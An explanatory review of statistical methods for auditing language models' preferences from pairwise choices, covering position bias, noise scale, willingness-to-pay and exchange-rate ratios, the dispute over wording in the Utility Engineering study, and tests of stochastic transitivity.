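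Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the position effects. Strong effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so the screenshot's layout was not responsible. The effects also changed over time. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row, so a correction estimated on the preview version would have made the bias worse.

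These figures don't show that position overrides strong preferences, because a model that picked the highest-placed of several equally good products would also produce a positive coefficient for the top row. The logit would treat this tie-breaking as a constant bonus in every choice. Indifference is a weaker explanation for the results of a separate test, in which Allouah and colleagues showed the models listings that were identical except that one was 1 per cent cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one in more than 63 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o in about a quarter. Newer models did better, but GPT-4.1 still missed some small discounts. Whether or not position caused these errors, one option was plainly better, so an even spread of choices wouldn't have meant that the options were equally good.

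### Separate error rates for the two orders

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, assumes that there is a correct ranking and does not model utilities. The method uses one error rate for when the better text comes first and another for when it comes second. Li asked six models to compare texts of five kinds, then estimated the error rates as those that best reproduced how far the win-loss tallies departed from a perfect ranking. ChatGPT's estimated error rate on short poems was 15.5 per cent when the better poem came first and 10 per cent when it came second. Error rates were mostly below 20 per cent for poems, slogans and abstracts, and between 20 and 50 per cent for meaningless text.

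Li reports that this model gave more coherent estimates than a Bradley-Terry model with a bias term. The comparison isn't quite fair to Bradley-Terry, because Li chose its bias term by minimizing or maximizing the spread of the scores rather than by maximum likelihood. The error-rate model applies the same error rates to close and lopsided pairs, although Buchanan and Foster found that position decides only the closer ones. It also can't represent a model that always answers "1", because that model's error rate is zero when the better text comes first and 100 per cent when it comes second, and Li searches only rates up to 50 per cent.

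### Adding "equal" or "neither"

The direct way to test for indifference is to include it among the possible answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added two answers to a set of moral dilemmas, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases the model cannot decide. It left both out of the rankings and reported their frequency separately. Adding these answers distinguishes indifference from inability to compare, which a forced choice between two options cannot do. The extra answers require a statistical model that allows ties, and they may change the odds between the original two. Each extra answer also has a letter and a position, so an auditor should rotate them along with the rest.

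Researchers who study human listeners also disagree about whether to offer a "no preference" answer. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) included one, against the international standard for this kind of test, to distinguish recordings that sound alike from recordings on which listeners disagree.

Adding a neutral answer seems to change language models' other choices very little. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added one to tests of social bias. The models used it, but when they chose a side, their preferences rarely moved by more than five percentage points, so forcing the choice had not created the bias in those tests. How often a model chose the neutral answer also had little to do with how biased its other answers were, so a high share of neutral answers doesn't show that a model is impartial.

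A low share is just as hard to interpret, because models underuse such answers even when they are correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. None chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3 per cent. These problems had correct answers, unlike a choice between a car and $3,000, but the results suggest that a model may pick A or B even when a more fitting answer is available.

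## Scale, and which utility numbers can be compared

An auditor who sees only choices can recover a utility gap divided by the scale of the noise, but not the gap itself. For example, if two tokens' scores differ by 1, a model choosing between them picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. An auditor who fits a logit to these choices and ignores temperature will report a utility gap of 1, 2 or 0.5, even though the scores never changed.

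In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study, the logit's weight on return is κ/τ and its weight on risk is −κβ/τ, where τ is the temperature, κ is the number of token-score units per unit of utility, and β is risk aversion. An auditor who knows the temperature can work out κ, but one who doesn't, as when testing a chatbot through its public website, can estimate only κ/τ.

### Scale and taste

Even at the same temperature, one model's scores may respond far more strongly than another's to the same difference in utility. Economists had this problem when comparing surveys. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned that logit weights from two data sets can differ because tastes differ or because one set of answers is noisier. They proposed fitting both data sets together, with the same tastes but a free multiplier for scale, and checking whether the fit gets significantly worse. If it does,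 tastes differ too. A simple version is to divide each weight in one data set by the matching weight in the other. If only the noise differs, the ratios should be about the same.

Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train made a related point in 2017 about differences between people in one survey. Someone who chooses carelessly has small weights on every attribute. The data would look the same if people who care little about price also happened to care little about everything else, so no one can distinguish the two explanations from choices alone.

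Estimates for two of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested show that raw weights can mislead. Gemma 4 31B has a κ of 1.482 and a β of 0.0045, and Llama 3.1 8B has a κ of 0.039 and a β of 0.0091. Relative to return, Gemma penalises risk about half as much as Llama does. Its raw risk weight, κβ, is about 19 times larger, which could be mistaken for much greater caution, but its weight on return, κ, is 38 times larger. A difference in noise alone would change both weights by the same factor, so it cannot explain the contrast between the models.

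The next table gives the figures for all seven open-weight models. The last column shows how many percentage points of extra return would compensate for 100 more units of R, the study's measure of risk (the squared standard deviation plus the squared return).

| Model | Weight on return (κ) | Raw risk weight (κβ × 1,000) | Return needed for 100 more R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 6.62 | 0.45 |
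| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 2.09 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 1.96 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.35 | 0.91 |

Llama 3.1 8B comes last by raw risk weight but second by the compensation it requires.

Choice rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The fitted weights imply that Gemma 4 chooses the riskier one 99 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 49 per cent. Lowering the second portfolio's standard deviation to 20 makes it clearly better by Llama's own fitted utility, but raises Llama's implied rate only to 53 per cent. Rates this close to one half mostly reflect Llama's small scale, so they are weak evidence of how it values the two portfolios.

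Scale also affects some measures of consistency. Buchanan and Foster score how far a third, clearly worse portfolio changes the odds between the first two, with higher scores for smaller changes. Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.92 out of 1 and Gemma 4 gets 0.12. These scores correspond to log-odds shifts of about 0.16 and 2.7. Dividing by κ converts the shifts to about 4.2 percentage points of return for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma. The conversion is rough because it starts from averages, but it suggests that Llama scores well largely because its token scores hardly respond to anything.

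### Dividing one weight by another

The usual remedy is to report ratios of weights, such as Buchanan and Foster's β, because a multiplier that all the weights share cancels.

Their robustness checks show that this helps. When they replaced their statistically efficient pairs of portfolios with randomly drawn pairs, κ rose by 7 to 47 per cent across all seven open-weight models, but β changed by at most 12 per cent. They also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated β from pairs the copies had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both miss their targets by more than three standard errors, although the paper says the targets lie inside the 95 per cent intervals. The differences are too small to matter in practice, so the method recovers a risk attitude well when the model has one of the assumed form.

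Raw weights and ratios can move in opposite directions. When Buchanan and Foster let Llama 3.1 8B reason before choosing, its raw risk weight rose to 2.6 times its former size, but its return weight rose to 4.7 times, so the ratio of risk weight to return weight, β, fell by 45 per cent. An auditor who compared only the raw risk weights would conclude that reasoning had made the model more cautious.

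A ratio removes only effects that multiply both weights by the same factor, and rewording the question can change one weight more than the other. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios to Llama 3.1 8B in a compact layout, its weight on return roughly halved but its weight on risk almost vanished. Its β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, so a model that looked risk-averse under another wording looked almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three wordings.

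Averaging choice rates over both orders of the options can distort ratios too, because a strong position bonus shrinks small preferences more than large ones.

### A risk parameter that noise can hide

How risk aversion enters the utility function also matters. Economists often value a payment of x dollars at x^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means greater risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster cite a 2018 result by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester that adding noise to utilities of this kind can make r impossible to identify.

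Suppose a chooser can have $2 for certain or toss a coin for $1 or $4, and its log-odds are ten times the difference in expected utility. The rate of choosing the certain $2 is then:

| r | Chooses the certain $2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 57% |

The rate of choosing the certain money starts to fall above an r of about 3, even though a more cautious chooser should take it more often. This happens because a high r makes the utility difference between the two options small relative to the noise. An r of 1.3 gives almost the same rate as an r of 10, so an auditor who saw only this choice could not tell mild caution from extreme caution. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem with their utility function, in which a larger β always makes the option with more R less attractive.

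### Willingness to pay

When one of the attributes is a price, willingness to pay for another attribute is that attribute's weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed. If a harbour view adds 0.5 to utility and each Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.002, the view is worth HK$250.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied this to AI travel assistants. They generated 480 descriptions of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, combined them into 240 pairs, and told three models to choose on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone and cancellation terms, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The researchers fitted a logit to each model's choices. The table shows the results for club access, with weights measured per standard deviation of each attribute.

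| Model | Weight on club access | Weight on price | Willingness to pay for club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

Gemini's weight on club access is five times Llama's, yet Gemini would pay less than half as much for that access. Gemini's weights are all large because its choices follow the logit formula closely. The answers came from runs at temperature 0, so the "noise" in the logit model is mostly variation in the choices that the formula fails to explain, and a closer fit gives a larger scale.

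In an earlier study of the same hotel attributes, human guests were willing to pay HK$437 for club access and HK$771 for a harbour view. The estimates for all three models were higher for the club and lower for the view. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only to give a sense of size, not as correct answers.

The researchers also ran the questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The estimates were similar to those at temperature 0, as expected if temperature cancels. Changes in the text had larger effects. When the researchers removed the detail that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, the value of club access fell by about half in all three models. When they described the harbour view at greater length, adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some increase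 makes sense here, because the longer text described a more attractive view. But the club's services were the same throughout, and a hotel could apparently raise what an AI agent will pay by writing more about them.

### When the denominator is close to zero

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose an attribute has a weight of 2 and price has a weight of −0.002 per dollar, with a standard error of 0.0005. The attribute is worth $1,000, and moving the price weight two standard errors either way gives a range of $667 to $2,000. If the price weight were −0.0005 with the same standard error, the estimate would be $4,000. The range would then start at $1,333, rise without limit as the price weight approached zero, and continue with negative values once the weight turned positive. Buchanan and Foster note that the standard approximation for the error of a ratio is unsuitable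 in or near such cases.

This happened when Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Its values for the other five attributes also rose, by factors of between 26 and 131. The simplest explanation is that the weight on price shrank, which raised all six ratios. Ignoring price is a reasonable response to the instruction. But no pair of rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the choices could show only that Gemini would pay at least that much for the club, and the rest of the HK$92,562 comes from the formula.

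When the researchers also gave Gemini three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the weight on price became positive. This made every estimate of willingness to pay negative, as if Gemini would pay to avoid a harbour view. When told instead that the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room. Price then predicted its choices perfectly, so the logit had no finite estimates. Reusens and colleagues treat a positive weight on price as a sign that the method has failed, and they excluded several smaller models partly for this reason.

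In cases like these, an auditor learns more from how often the model accepts a specific trade, such as paying HK$1,600 extra for club access, than from the ratio.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed ratios in this field are the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated between human lives. They asked language models to compare outcomes in which some number of people from a given group were saved, and obtained a utility for each outcome from their Thurstone model. For each group X, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

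U(N people from X) = a(X)·ln N + b(X)

The slope a(X) shows how much utility grows with the number of people, and b(X) is the utility of saving one. To find how many people from group Y are worth as much as N from group X, one sets the two utilities equal and solves for the number M:

M = exp( (a(X)·ln N + b(X) − b(Y)) / a(Y) )

If both groups have the same slope a, this simplifies to

M/N = exp( (b(X) − b(Y)) / a )

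The exchange rate is therefore exponential in a utility gap divided by a slope. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it meets the basic requirement of scale invariance. But the slope can be close to zero, which makes the ratio sensitive to small errors in the slope, and the exponential magnifies any error in the ratio.

Suppose the utility of saving one person differs by 0.46 between two groups. If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose to save the person from the favoured group only 63 per cent of the time. The exchange rate between the groups could still be almost anything, depending on how quickly utility grows with the number of people saved.

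| Slope a | Utility added by doubling the number saved | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 99 to 1 |

A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that it slightly favours one group and responds only weakly to numbers. The rate alone doesn't show which fault the model has. The rate may also be imprecise. If the slope is 0.2 and the gap has a standard error of 0.1, the 95 per cent interval for a rate of ten to one runs from about 4 to about 27.

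This method produced GPT-4o's exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, and a similar rate between Christian and atheist lives. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They excluded any group whose utilities had a mean squared error above 0.05 around the fitted curve. This is a sensible check on the curve's shape, but it doesn't exclude groups with shallow slopes.

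### The dispute over the wording

The prompt behind these rates gives the model two observations and asks which implied state of the world it would prefer. Soon after the paper appeared, a critic reran the experiment with the released code and argued that models might treat the question as a choice between two pieces of news. Someone who hears that a stranger has recovered from an illness may not infer that somebody else will die.

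The original options mentioned only the people saved. The critic rewrote each one to cover both groups, so that one option would say that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other would say the reverse. With the new wording, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The groups stayed in the same order, with Nigerian lives ranked above Japanese and Japanese above American, and Muslim lives ranked above atheist and atheist above Christian.

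Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, replied that the team had designed the prompt to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether one outcome rules out the other. He argued that stating this explicitly would describe different states of the world, so the utilities shouldn't be expected to be identical. He also considered it fair to describe the results as a higher valuation of lives in one country than in another, and reported that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates.

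The critic answered that a preference between pieces of news need not be a bias. For example, news that an American has been cured of malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. Mazeika pointed out that the experiment mentioned only terminal illness, which exists everywhere. That seems right, so the malaria example is a poor explanation of the original results. But Mazeika also maintained that the options in this experiment were already clearly mutually exclusive. If so, it is hard to see why stating who dies lowered the rates so much.

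The rerun doesn't show why the rates fell. The models may have misread the original question, as the critic believed. The new wording may also have drawn more attention to the numbers by stating how many people die as well as how many are saved. That would steepen the slope, which would pull the rates towards 1 even if the gap between nationalities stayed the same. With a gap of 0.365, for example, raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.69 would lower the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. Names such as "United States" may also affect the choice simply by appearing in an option. In the new wording, both options name both groups, so much of this effect would cancel.

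A later replication on newer models provides some support for the third explanation. It again found unequal rates between groups, although Grok 4's were closer to equal. It also found very different values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two phrases for largely the same people. If the values reflected the people themselves, they should be similar under either name.

Mazeika also reported that the rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, though he gave no figures in his reply. He compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people. Rates "much closer to 1" don't establish that the effect disappears in reasoning models, though some readers concluded that it does. Still, a rate measured from single-letter answers may not describe a model that thinks before it chooses. Whether such answers predict actions is a separate question.

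### How both sides can be right about robustness

In the wording checks described earlier, Mazeika and colleagues found that mean utilities from different versions of the prompt were highly correlated. This is compatible with the critic's finding that a single change of wording produced rates that differed by a factor of about four.

One reason is that the tests changed different things. The phrasing test replaced questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" with close equivalents, but didn't add information about who would die in each option.

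The other reason is that a correlation can stay high even when the scale of the utilities or the exchange rates change. If a new prompt halved every utility, the correlation with the old utilities would still be exactly 1, although every choice would become less decisive. The halving wouldn't change the exchange rates, which don't depend on scale. A small shift in one group's utilities relative to the others would change them, but it would barely affect a correlation across a broad list of outcomes.

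With a slope of 0.2, the fall from 6.2 to 1.7 requires the utility gap between American and Japanese lives to shrink by only 0.26. In a direct choice between one person from each country, the rate of choosing the Japanese person would fall from 60 to 53 per cent. If the list contains 500 outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the new wording raises the utilities of the 20 outcomes about American lives by 0.26, the correlation between the old and new utilities would be about 0.999.

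The same arithmetic applies to errors in the fit. The critic noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika attributed such swaps to noisy data and to asking about only some of the pairs. As he recalled, utilities estimated this way correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities estimated from all pairs. A correlation of 0.95 is enough to distinguish the utility of a cure for a disease from that of a kayak, but it leaves a typical error of about 0.3 standard deviations in each outcome's utility, more than the 0.26 in the example above. Fitting a curve through several quantities averages out some of this error, but only the part that differs from one quantity to the next.

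An auditor can measure an exchange rate without relying on fitted distances by looking for the point at which a model switches from saving one group to saving the other. That point depends only on the order of the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with money in another experiment. They offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, with delays of up to 60 months and sums of up to $30,000, and estimated the sum at which each model was indifferent. To apply this to lives, an auditor would hold one group's number fixed and raise the other's until the model's choice reversed. If the model still hadn't switched at the largest number tested, the auditor could report that the rate lies beyond that number, without using a curve to guess how far.

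## Transitivity, and which inconsistencies noise can explain

Looking for a switching point makes sense only if a model's preferences form an order. A chooser who prefers the athlete to the executive and the executive to the pensioner should also prefer the athlete to the pensioner. Economists call this transitivity. When choices vary from one question to the next, the rule has to apply to probabilities, and it has stronger and weaker versions.

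If option A beats option B at least half the time, and B beats option C at least half the time, each rule below sets a minimum for how often A must beat C.

| Rule | A must beat C at least this often | Minimum if A beats B 80% and B beats C 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Half the time | 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | The smaller of the other two rates | 60% |
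| Strong stochastic transitivity | The larger of the other two rates | 80% |
| Triangle inequality | The sum of the other two rates, minus 1 | 40% |

Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter version of moderate transitivity, but no finite set of answers could distinguish the two versions.

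The triangle inequality instead follows from assuming that a complete ranking guides each choice, though the ranking can change between occasions. Whenever the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, both must hold on at least 40 per cent of occasions, so A must beat C at least that often. This holds whatever the distribution of the noise, so every random utility model obeys the inequality. An auditor can check it by adding the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A, which can't total more than 2.

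| Model | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone's law with unequal variances or correlated errors | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Mixture of rankings | Not always | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bradley-Terry and Case V obey the strong rule because they are single-utility models, in which a larger gap between two scores never lowers the probability of choosing the better option. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The models still obey the rule if a fixed rate of random guessing is added, because the probability still rises with the gap.

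### One volatile option

Unequal variances alone can break the strong rule. Let the utilities of A, B and C be independent and normally distributed, with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.

| Pair | Gap in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.9998 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 1 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

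The strong rule would require A to beat C 99.98 per cent of the time. A actually wins only 63 per cent of the time, because C's utility varies so much. The moderate rule holds, since 0.63 is above 0.57. Henry Halff proved in 1976 that it must hold for any model of this kind:

1. In Thurstone's law, the probability depends on the gap in means divided by the standard deviation of the difference.
2. These standard deviations behave like distances. The one for A and C is never larger than the sum of the ones for A and B and for B and C.
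3. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least the sum of the two smaller gaps divided by the sum of their two standard deviations.
4. That fraction is a weighted average of the ratios for the two closer pairs, so it can't be below the smaller of them.

The proof also covers correlated errors. He and Natenzon proved the converse, that any set of pairwise probabilities that obeys their moderate rule fits some model that divides a utility gap by a distance.

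People often break the strong rule in this way. In a story that He and Natenzon credit to L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still can't decide when a bell is added to the bicycle, but would immediately pick the bicycle with the bell over the one without. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the shapes were similar but only 67 per cent when they differed, although the smaller rectangle had the same area in both cases. Both patterns are compatible with the moderate rule.

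### Three consistent rankings that produce a cycle

Suppose a chooser follows the ranking ABC on a third of occasions, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The chooser therefore expresses each of these preferences two-thirds of the time, and the majority preferences form a cycle. This breaks even the weak rule, although every choice follows a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

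This mixture is a probability distribution over rankings, so it is a random utility model in the sense that Henry Block and Jacob Marschak set out around 1960. It also fits the formula U = V + ε. If the options get utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in the order of whichever ranking applies, each option has an average utility V of 2 and an error ε that is +1, 0 or −1 equally often. The errors have identical distributions but are not independent, and if they were, every pair would split evenly.

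The three probabilities in this cycle add up to 2, the most that the triangle inequality allows. If each preference held 70 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce that cycle. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question and its answers form a cycle, the total is 3, and no random utility model can account for it.

Mixtures and unequal noise can also explain the same data. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. The last rate is 23 percentage points too low for the strong rule. The reason may be that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but Si shows that the figures also fit a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and 39 per cent put fruit snacks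 first. Rates of 90, 90 and 60 per cent would rule out both explanations, because they break the moderate rule and the triangle inequality.

### The dispute over human intransitivity

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive. Eight students chose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. They saw each of the ten pairs twenty times, with other questions in between so that they wouldn't remember their answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time, and he reported cycles in these majority preferences.

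In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that such cycles don't establish intransitive preferences. They imagine an academic adviser who chooses between two meeting places proposed by a student. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She explains that she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. A colleague whose corresponding rates are 90, 90 and 30 per cent has no majority cycle, but his choices can't come from any set of rankings, because the three rates add up to 2.1 and the maximum for rankings is 2.

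The statistics behind Tversky's claim are also in doubt. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data and found that only one of the violations of the weak rule he reported was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it didn't consider mixtures of rankings.

They tested the mixture explanation on 107 data sets in which many people had each made a few choices. Twelve fell outside what a mixture allows, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. They put little weight on this result because people may not have judged the pairs independently, but they reached the same conclusion after examining studies with repeated choices. A good fit doesn't prove that people have several rankings. With three options, two-thirds of all possible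 sets of choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality, and three-quarters satisfy the weak rule. Both tests are harder to pass with more options.

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested the moral choices of 28 people individually and found that each person's choices were consistent with noisy choice from a single transitive preference.

### A test on seven language models

Chawla and colleagues ran a similar test on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Besides the Moral Machine question, they asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task used 50 items and presented the options in both orders, with four wordings of the prompt. The wordings were two phrasings of the question, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian". Cities and isotopes have correct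 answers, so inconsistency on those tasks isn't evidence of conflicting values.

The test has four steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49, known as its Borda count, and use it to put the items in each of the 19,600 possible triples in order.
2. In each triple, measure how far the top item's win rate over the bottom item falls short of the larger of the other two rates. If there is no shortfall, count zero. The average over all triples is the deficit.
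3. Fit a curve that predicts win rates from differences in Borda count. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so it stands in for single-utility models without assuming normal or logistic noise.
4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from this curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and count how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the observed one.

The simulation is necessary because estimated win rates fluctuate, so even a chooser who obeys the strong rule will show some shortfalls. In the example with the volatile option, the shortfall is 0.37.

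Chawla and colleagues rejected the single-utility model for nearly every combination of model and task. When they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, every result was significant at the 5 per cent level, and most had the lowest p-value that 1,000 simulations can give. The next table shows the median amount, in percentage points, by which the observed deficit exceeded the average simulated deficit.

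| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.02 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

With so many answers, a tiny departure from the strong rule can be statistically significant. Qwen 3.6's excess on city populations is only 0.02 percentage points, which would make no difference to an audit. It could also come from the test, because Borda counts are a good substitute for utilities only when the utilities are fairly close together. The excesses of eight or nine percentage points on the Moral Machine are much harder to dismiss.

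Position bias can still produce a cycle when the order is held fixed. In each of these tests, the lower-numbered item always comes first or always comes second, so any position bonus always favours either the lower-numbered or the higher-numbered item. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and coming first adds 1. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, item 1 beats item 2 and item 2 beats item 3, both with log-odds of 0.25, but item 3 beats item 1 with log-odds of 0.5. These preferences form a cycle even though each item has a fixed utility.

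Pooling the two orders removes this problem if the bonus is the same for every pair, because the average rate still rises with the utility gap. The pooled test is therefore better evidence of something beyond a simple order effect. However, it also pools the four wordings, which might each produce a different ranking. Averaging the two orders within each wording would have dealt with both problems.

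Option labels could also contribute. According to the published procedure, the software draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for all the repeats. If a model picks certain letters more often, this could bias each pair differently, and more repeats wouldn't remove the effect.

### Which models the test rejects

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity. The volatile option and the three rotating rankings are both counterexamples. Their test rejects only the single-utility model. Their narrower conclusion, that the violations don't fit "any i.i.d. noise model", is correct if position and labels didn't cause the violations.

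The model in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the strong rule. A mixture of rankings can break it too. Failing the test therefore doesn't by itself rule out that model or random utility in general.

An auditor would have to find violations of the moderate rule to reject the unequal-variance model. This would be a demanding test, because with five options the moderate rule allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of the ten pairwise probabilities that the weak rule allows. To reject random utility in general, an auditor could look for violations of the triangle inequality. Chawla and colleagues report neither test. They do report a measure called MST, but it concerns a multiplicative rule, like the one behind Bradley-Terry, that is stricter than strong transitivity.

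Counting violations of moderate transitivity would also help separate correlated noise from several rankings, which they acknowledge their data can't do. Normally distributed errors satisfy moderate transitivity even when correlated, so clear violations would favour several rankings over that kind of noise.

The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman is more relevant to *Utility Engineering*, because Thurstone's law rules out majority cycles whatever the variances. But it is one example out of 19,600 triples, and some cycles will appear by chance when choices are close to evenly split.

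### Why cycle counts look better

A model can have very few cycles and still fail the test that Chawla and colleagues used, so these results are compatible with other reports that language models are almost perfectly transitive. Mazeika and colleagues put the probability of a cycle below 1 per cent in the largest models, and Buchanan and Foster found transitivity scores at or near the maximum in all twelve of theirs. Both studies looked only at majority preferences, so they tested only the weak rule. The example with the volatile option would score as perfectly transitive in both, although it breaks the strong rule by 37 points.

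Easy comparisons also keep the count low, just as they raise accuracy on held-out pairs. A list that ranges from kayaks to asteroid impacts has many easy comparisons, whereas a list of fifty people in the path of a car has fewer because its options are much more alike.

Cycle counts are also a poor measure of how far a set of preferences is from a consistent order. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, because every number in between completes one. In both cases, reversing that one preference would restore a perfect order.

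### Intransitive judges

Cycles are more common when language models judge the quality of text. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now long out of date, to compare the answers 20 AI systems gave to a varied set of instructions. They calculated each judge's preference from its token probabilities and averaged over both orders of each pair of answers.

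They first examined four sets of three systems and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences formed a cycle. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo was 4 per cent when the systems differed clearly in quality and 8 per cent when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was between 21 and 23 per cent in every set, close to the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. Position bias probably explains most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's cycles. Reversing the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96 per cent of instructions.

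GPT-4 Turbo's preferences sometimes formed cycles even on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias isn't the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are of similar quality.

They also point out that a cycle count does not distinguish small violations of transitivity from large ones. A judge that always prefers A to B and B to C counts as intransitive whether it prefers A to C 49 per cent of the time or never. They regard the 49 per cent case as much closer to transitivity. It is closer to passing the weak rule, but no random utility model could produce it, because any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C.

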